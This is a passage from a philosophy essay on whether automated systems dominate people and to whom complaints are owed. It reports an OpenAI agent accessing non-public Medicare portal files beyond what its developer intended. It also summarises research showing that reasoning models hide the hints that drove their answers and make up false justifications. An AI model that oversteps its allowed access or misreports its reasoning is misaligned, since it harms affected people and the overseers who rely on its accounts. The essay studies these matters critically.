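In a more recent incident, a system took actions its developer did not want. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses nearly a hundred pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. The agent was an internal system without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. It turned to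 the portal on 19 June after failing to get data from another health agency.

OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of earlier tests and training runs. The company first reported it on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after it happened, in an email to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email went to a shared inbox meant for tips from the public, where nobody noticed it until the next afternoon. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

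According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said publicly in late September that Australia had expressed "extreme concern" to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that he was deeply disappointed by the delay. Albanese also wanted investigators to explain why the government's own systems had missed the breach. OpenAI said that "our models took actions we did not intend" and that it had found no evidence that patient records had been accessed.

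Matthias's argument fits that statement less well than it might seem to. OpenAI did not choose what the agent did, but it decided to run the agent without the usual safeguards, and people can ask it to justify that decision. Similarly, Miller's colleague who shuts the door without checking the room does not intend to lock anyone in, but can still be asked to justify not checking. The delay in telling Australia also resulted from what people at OpenAI did, so the agent's unpredictability cannot excuse it.

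The legal position was less clear. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* says that OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they could currently choose whether to report such incidents, and that they would welcome a law requiring them to. *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, on the news site HeadTopics, says the agent broke no current law. It adds that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, but the lack of a report does not show that there was no crime.

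On 10 November the government accepted all eighteen recommendations of a review into the incident. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not publish the review's findings, and that the review had recommended only that it "consider" mandatory reporting. Albanese nevertheless said that reporting would be compulsory. He promised a regulator that could impose significant penalties, as part of legislation planned for 2027.

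The incident does not establish (B), which says that nobody can be held responsible. So far OpenAI has faced public criticism and questions from parliament but no legal penalty, and it could have been responsible all along without being penalised. The incident is not a clear case of domination either. The agent could open files it had no right to see, but no Australian needed its permission to do anything. OpenAI's discretion over whether to tell anyone about the breach is more like the power that worries republicans, because Australians had no way to make the company report it. But OpenAI is a company and can answer for how it used that discretion.

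The government is also considering a new criminal offence. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* reports that a developer could be guilty if its model did something harmful and the developer had not taken reasonable measures to prevent this. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was loaded. The offence is close to the indirect blame that Hindriks and Veluwenkamp have in mind, since it would punish the developer for its own carelessness rather than treat the model's act as the developer's. A developer who had taken every reasonable measure would not be guilty, even if its model did the same thing.

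## Who can be asked to end the domination when the system cannot answer

Burke's proposed offence would apply to developers, not to their models. People who live under a machine's power may likewise have to complain to someone other than the machine. This may seem to count against the permissive view, because it is odd to complain about a master who could not understand the complaint.

### Three roles that usually fall to one person

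The kindly slave-owner holds power over her slave, owes it to him to give that power up, and is the person he would ask for his freedom if he dared. But different people can fill these roles. An owner who inherited his slaves and is legally barred from freeing them still holds power over them, but the legislature owes it to them to end that power, because only it can change the law.

The person who hears a complaint may not owe anything either. The Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) describes a Polish draft law for people who find work through apps. A worker who thinks she is really an employee could apply to the National Labour Inspectorate or go to a labour court. Neither body misclassified her, and the company is the one that owes her an employee's rights, but both bodies can hear her case and act on it.

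On the permissive view, the fleet system holds the power over the courier. The company owes it to her to remove that power, because it put the system in charge and could require a manager to approve every suspension. She can also complain to the company, whose staff can read a letter and change how the business works. If the company collapses and its servers keep running, the state owes it to her to switch them off, although no official chose the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Roman republicans distinguished *dominium*, domination by private parties, from *imperium*, domination by the state. Their modern successors expect the state to prevent *dominium* without practising *imperium*.

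This means that the courier can sensibly complain about a machine's power without having to complain to the machine. It does not prove that the system is a dominator, since the state also owes people flood defences, and floods do not dominate anyone.

### Quarrelling and negotiating

The case for requiring an addressee goes back to Strawson's *Freedom and Resentment* (1962). Strawson notes that when someone treads on our hand, it may hurt just as much if he does it by accident, but we resent it only if he does it out of malice or contempt.

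Strawson distinguishes two kinds of excuse. "He didn't know" and "he was pushed" make it wrong to resent a man for this particular injury, but we could still resent him for others. "He's only a child" and "he's deranged" suggest that we shouldn't respond to him with resentment at all. We may then take what Strawson calls the objective attitude and see him as someone to manage, treat or train. We can still fear him, pity him or even love him in some ways. We can fight him and negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to quarrel or reason with him.

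The deluded king's cooks have to treat him like this, as the courier does the fleet system. For Strawson, making a moral demand on someone just is being prone to resentment or indignation when he disregards it. So if it makes no sense to resent the system, neither does making a moral demand on it.

However, a prudent slave also manages his owner. He studies her moods, picks his moment and never quarrels with her, although she is capable of it. Strawson thinks we can take the objective attitude towards normal adults too, for instance to escape the strain of dealing with them. The slave has a stronger motive, because a quarrel could get him whipped. Having to manage someone instead of reasoning with them is therefore no evidence that they are not one's master.

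Strawson also thinks that the two attitudes shade into each other. Parents hold a young child to account partly as a rehearsal, and the rehearsals gradually become genuine. This could happen with machines, but only if they were developing the capacities that children develop, because holding a machine to account would not by itself make it answerable.

### What Darwall thinks a demand presupposes

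Stephen Darwall developed a similar idea in his book *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). He restates it in a shorter article, "Law and the Second-Person Standpoint" (2007), where he imagines that someone is standing on your foot. You could get him to see that you are in pain, perhaps just by grimacing. Your pain gives him a reason to move that anyone able to help would share. Or you could demand that he move, because it is your foot and he has no right to stand on it. He can accept this reason only if he accepts that you have the authority to make the demand and that he is accountable to you if he ignores it.

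Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, because it depends on what one person can demand of another. He thinks that moral rights consist partly in the standing to make such demands. On Darwall's account, someone who scrupulously avoided treading on people's feet but denied that he was answerable to anyone for it would not be recognising anyone's right. Republicans make a similar complaint about the kindly owner, who may treat her slave well without accepting that he can demand it of her.

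When you demand something of someone, you also assume that he can see why he should do it, at least once you have pointed it out. You assume this when you hold a man responsible for getting off your foot, but you don't have to when you advise him to take his medicine, because you can tell him to trust you. Darwall calls the ability to recognise demands and hold oneself to them second-personal competence.

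He thinks even military orders presuppose it. A sergeant who orders a private to do ten push-ups assumes that the private can accept her authority and blame himself if he disobeys. If she assumed only that he feared detention, she would be threatening him rather than holding him responsible.

### Whether a claim against the system is empty

Darwall does not discuss machines in the article, but someone could use his account to argue as follows:

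1. To have a claim against something is to have the standing to demand that it do, or not do, certain things.
2. One can make a demand only of something that can recognise it as a reason and act on it.
3. The fleet system cannot do this.
4. So the courier has no claim against the fleet system.
5. A person is dominated only by something against which she has a claim.
6. So the fleet system does not dominate her.

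The third step is plausible for the fleet system, but it may not be true of every machine. In *Beyond Personhood*, Dai (2024) applies the conditions for responsibility from Pettit and List's *Group Agency*. Dai accepts that a language model might represent complex moral judgements, but doubts that it has enough control to act on them. Such a lack of control wouldn't help show that a machine can dominate without being answerable, because a machine with no control over what it does to people would hardly dominate them either. The fleet system does control suspensions, but it has no tendency to treat the courier's objection as a reason. If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that a system could have a sense of justice without having experiences, a better system might have that tendency.

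The fifth step is much weaker. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a complaint of domination is always against other people, but the courier has such a complaint. It is about the system's power, and she can make it against the company for leaving her job to the system.

The case is harder when there is nobody to complain to. Suppose a sailor is shipwrecked on an island whose only inhabitant is an armed man with severe delusions. The man controls the only spring and lets the sailor drink as long as the sailor pretends to be his long-lost brother. The sailor can't hold him responsible, and nobody else knows that either of them is there. On the argument above, the sailor is very unlucky but not dominated.

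One day a naval ship anchors off the island, and its captain could disarm the man. The sailor can now address a demand to somebody. If domination requires only that somebody can receive the complaint, the sailor became dominated when the ship arrived. That is absurd, because he was already pretending to be the man's brother the day before. If the man himself must be able to receive the complaint, the sailor is still not dominated, and it is hard to say what the captain would be rescuing him from. Danger is part of the answer, but it does not explain why the sailor pretended to be the man's brother.

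A follower of Darwall can reply that nobody has wronged the sailor. Darwall holds that having a moral obligation requires being accountable to someone for it, so a man who is not accountable cannot violate one. This may be right, but the sailor can be unfree even if nobody has wronged him. Darwall's account of rights allows for this. Pain in a trodden foot gives anyone who can relieve it a reason to do so, whether or not someone is in a position to demand it. The sailor's unfreedom could likewise give the captain a reason to help as soon as he learned of it.

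Another reply is that a claim can exist before anyone voices it. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Second-Person Standpoint* notes that, for Darwall, some demands are "in force" from the moral community's point of view. If the courier's company hid its owners behind a chain of shell companies, she would not know whom to write to, but the owners would still owe her an appeal. This reply works when the right addressee is hard to find, but it does not help the sailor, because the islander could not recognise a demand even if it were in force.

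If nobody could switch off a superintelligence, everyone would be under its power with no prospect of rescue. Its builders could not have a duty to remove it, because they would be unable to. Anyone who objects to such a power therefore has to address the builders and governments before it exists. If the machine could recognise demands, people could ask it to give up its power, but they would be no freer, because it could still refuse, just as a kindly owner can refuse a slave who asks for freedom.

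### Blaming officials and criticising machines

Sparks and Jayaram, who want software to replace officials' discretion, admit that most people would feel uneasy if a machine sent them to prison, even if the sentence were perfectly just. They first consider an explanation from Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, who think a democratic decision should come from someone who might have been on the receiving end of it. Unlike a program, a juror could one day be a defendant.

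Sparks and Jayaram doubt that this is enough. They imagine a society that picks a few children at random and makes them rulers for life. The rulers and citizens could have been in each other's positions, but the rulers' decisions would hardly be democratic. And in real societies, most judges are unlikely ever to be in the position of the people they sentence.

Sparks and Jayaram think it matters more that judgement goes both ways. A judge assesses a defendant's conduct, and the defendant can assess the judge's. In a caste system this is one-sided, because the lower castes may not reproach the higher ones. People can criticise an automated system's decisions, but they cannot blame or resent the system. Sparks and Jayaram compare this to dealing with a clerk who has no discretion. People can complain about the decision, but once they realise the clerk was only following rules, they have nobody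 to blame and feel they have lost some control. They could blame whoever designed the system, but the further the designer is from the decision, the easier it is for the designer to say nobody could have foreseen it.

Blame also gives people some influence. An official may give way because he doesn't want people to resent him, so he is vulnerable to them, as they are to him. Sparks and Jayaram suggest that this mutual vulnerability might make people less dominated.

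Sparks and Jayaram put this forward tentatively, and caution is warranted because the official is usually much less vulnerable than the citizen. A prisoner's reproaches may make a judge sleep badly, but that is a much smaller harm than imprisonment. The influence also depends on the official's character, because blame works well on conscientious people and hardly at all on thick-skinned ones. They also point out that husbands and wives have always been able to resent each other, even when the law gave husbands nearly all the power.

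Still, something seems to be missing when there is no one to blame. Sparks and Jayaram imagine a marriage in which the partners have equal influence over decisions and can contest them, but neither is ever hurt or angered by what the other does. They think it lacks something essential, though they add that society is not like a marriage. The missing element is probably intimacy, which few people want from a public body such as the parole board.

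### Changing a decision without blaming anyone

Customers of the bank with an independent panel can get a refusal overturned even though nobody is to blame for it. So contestation does not require blame, but it does require more than a way to complain. The person affected must be able to start the procedure, whoever runs it must consider her objections, and the result must bind the people in power. If the bank could ignore the result, its customers would still depend on its goodwill.

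Blame might still help make such procedures work. McGeer (2014) reads Strawson as defending our practices of holding people responsible partly by their consequences. If blame matters only because it makes powerful people behave better, a good appeals procedure could replace much of it. Strawson himself says that these practices express our nature and are not just tools for regulating behaviour. But even if he is right, the courier who wins her appeal and has nobody to resent has lost a way of expressing herself but is still protected against suspension.

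Dai reaches a similar conclusion about where to direct objections. Dai argues that we should treat an AI system as the outcome of a political process, in which people with conflicting aims decide what it will do, and ask whether that process was legitimate. On this approach, the couriers should contest the decision to reward only speed. This could help them more than many individual appeals, although the courier who lost her account on Tuesday also needs someone to review her case.

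### Whether a system can give its actual reasons

Knowing the reasons for a decision makes it easier to contest. Answering for a decision means giving the reasons that actually produced it. Many current systems can give reasons in fluent prose, but those may not be the reasons that produced the decision. If the fleet system included a language model, it could send the courier a polite message saying that it had suspended her for three late deliveries, even if the suspension had another cause.

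Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They asked each model multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent.

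In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer, and rewarded it for choosing that answer. The model learned to choose the wrong answer more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the test settings it mentioned the hint less than 2 per cent of the time. Sometimes it made up an argument that the wrong answer was right.

Both models are now several generations old, and newer ones may do better. The questions were also artificial, and a model may be more likely to write down its real reasons when it has to work through them to solve a problem. But the training experiment closely resembles the courier's case. A system that had learned to suspend couriers who refuse long trips, because this speeds up deliveries, might report that it suspended her for lateness. She could then prove that she was never late without addressing the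 real reason for her suspension.

Human managers also give false reasons, sometimes without realising it. A tribunal can question a manager and read their emails, but it cannot repeat the decision to see whether they would have dismissed a more cheerful worker. Engineers can often run a similar test on software by changing one fact about the courier and checking whether the system still suspends her. Chen and colleagues used the same method when they added and removed hints. So the best evidence of a system's reasons may come from tests rather than its own explanations, and the company can answer for a decision that the system cannot explain truthfully.

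A procedure can also make hidden reasons matter less. If a suspension must end once the courier disproves the stated reason, she gets her account back whatever the real reason was. But the system could suspend her again on another pretext, and if it kept doing so, she would also need the tests.

### To whom European law addresses the claim

Three provisions of European Union law deal with decisions like the one about the courier, and each gives her a claim against an organisation rather than the software.

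Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions, including one for decisions that are necessary for a contract, but even then the person can contest the decision, give her own point of view and demand that a human intervene. Her claim is against the "controller", whoever decides why and how to process her data. The word "solely" weakens this right, because a company can argue that the article doesn't apply if an employee clicks "approve" on each decision.

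The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, fits the courier's case better. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* reports that workers will also be able to contest decisions and have a human review the significant ones. The courier's claim is against the platform. The Legal 500's *The EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) explains that the directive also presumes she is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls her work. The platform must then prove otherwise, and cannot do so just by pointing to a contract that calls her self-employed.

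Under these rules, the company could no longer leave suspensions to a system that nobody reviews. But the person who decides instead might be much like the manager who can suspend the courier at will. The courier is better off only if that person has to give reasons and somebody outside the company can overrule a bad decision. Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) therefore asks governments to give labour inspectors enough resources to enforce the new laws.

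Most couriers cannot yet use these rights. A directive requires member states to pass their own laws, and the deadline for this one was 2 December 2026. According to Human Rights Watch, only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia had passed theirs by late November, and eight countries, including Germany, had not even published a draft. In a country that has missed the deadline, the courier's complaint is partly against her government, which was required to pass the law. The European Commission can take such a government to the EU's Court of Justice, which can fine it. In 2025 the court fined Spain 6.8 million euros, plus 19,700 euros a day, over a directive on work-life balance. Employers' groups have asked the Commission to rewrite parts of the platform directive, so some governments may be waiting to see whether it changes.

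Article 86 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) covers "high-risk" systems, including many that allocate work or decide on dismissals. If an organisation uses such a system to make a decision that seriously affects someone, that person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not give them a right to have the decision changed. The Act was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has postponed the main duties for systems used in employment until 2 December 2027. It is debatable whether the delay also covers Article 86, which is in a different chapter from those duties.

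Under these provisions, the courier can ask for an explanation or a review without proving that anyone is to blame or that the system has a will, so the law can protect her without settling who her dominator is. But each provision needs an organisation that can receive her claim, as Air Canada did when it had to answer for its chatbot and OpenAI did when Australia complained about its agent. If her company has collapsed and its servers are still suspending people, an insolvency administrator might take its place. If there is no administrator, or nobody can get into the servers, a right to an explanation is of little use, and she needs a public authority with the power to disconnect them.
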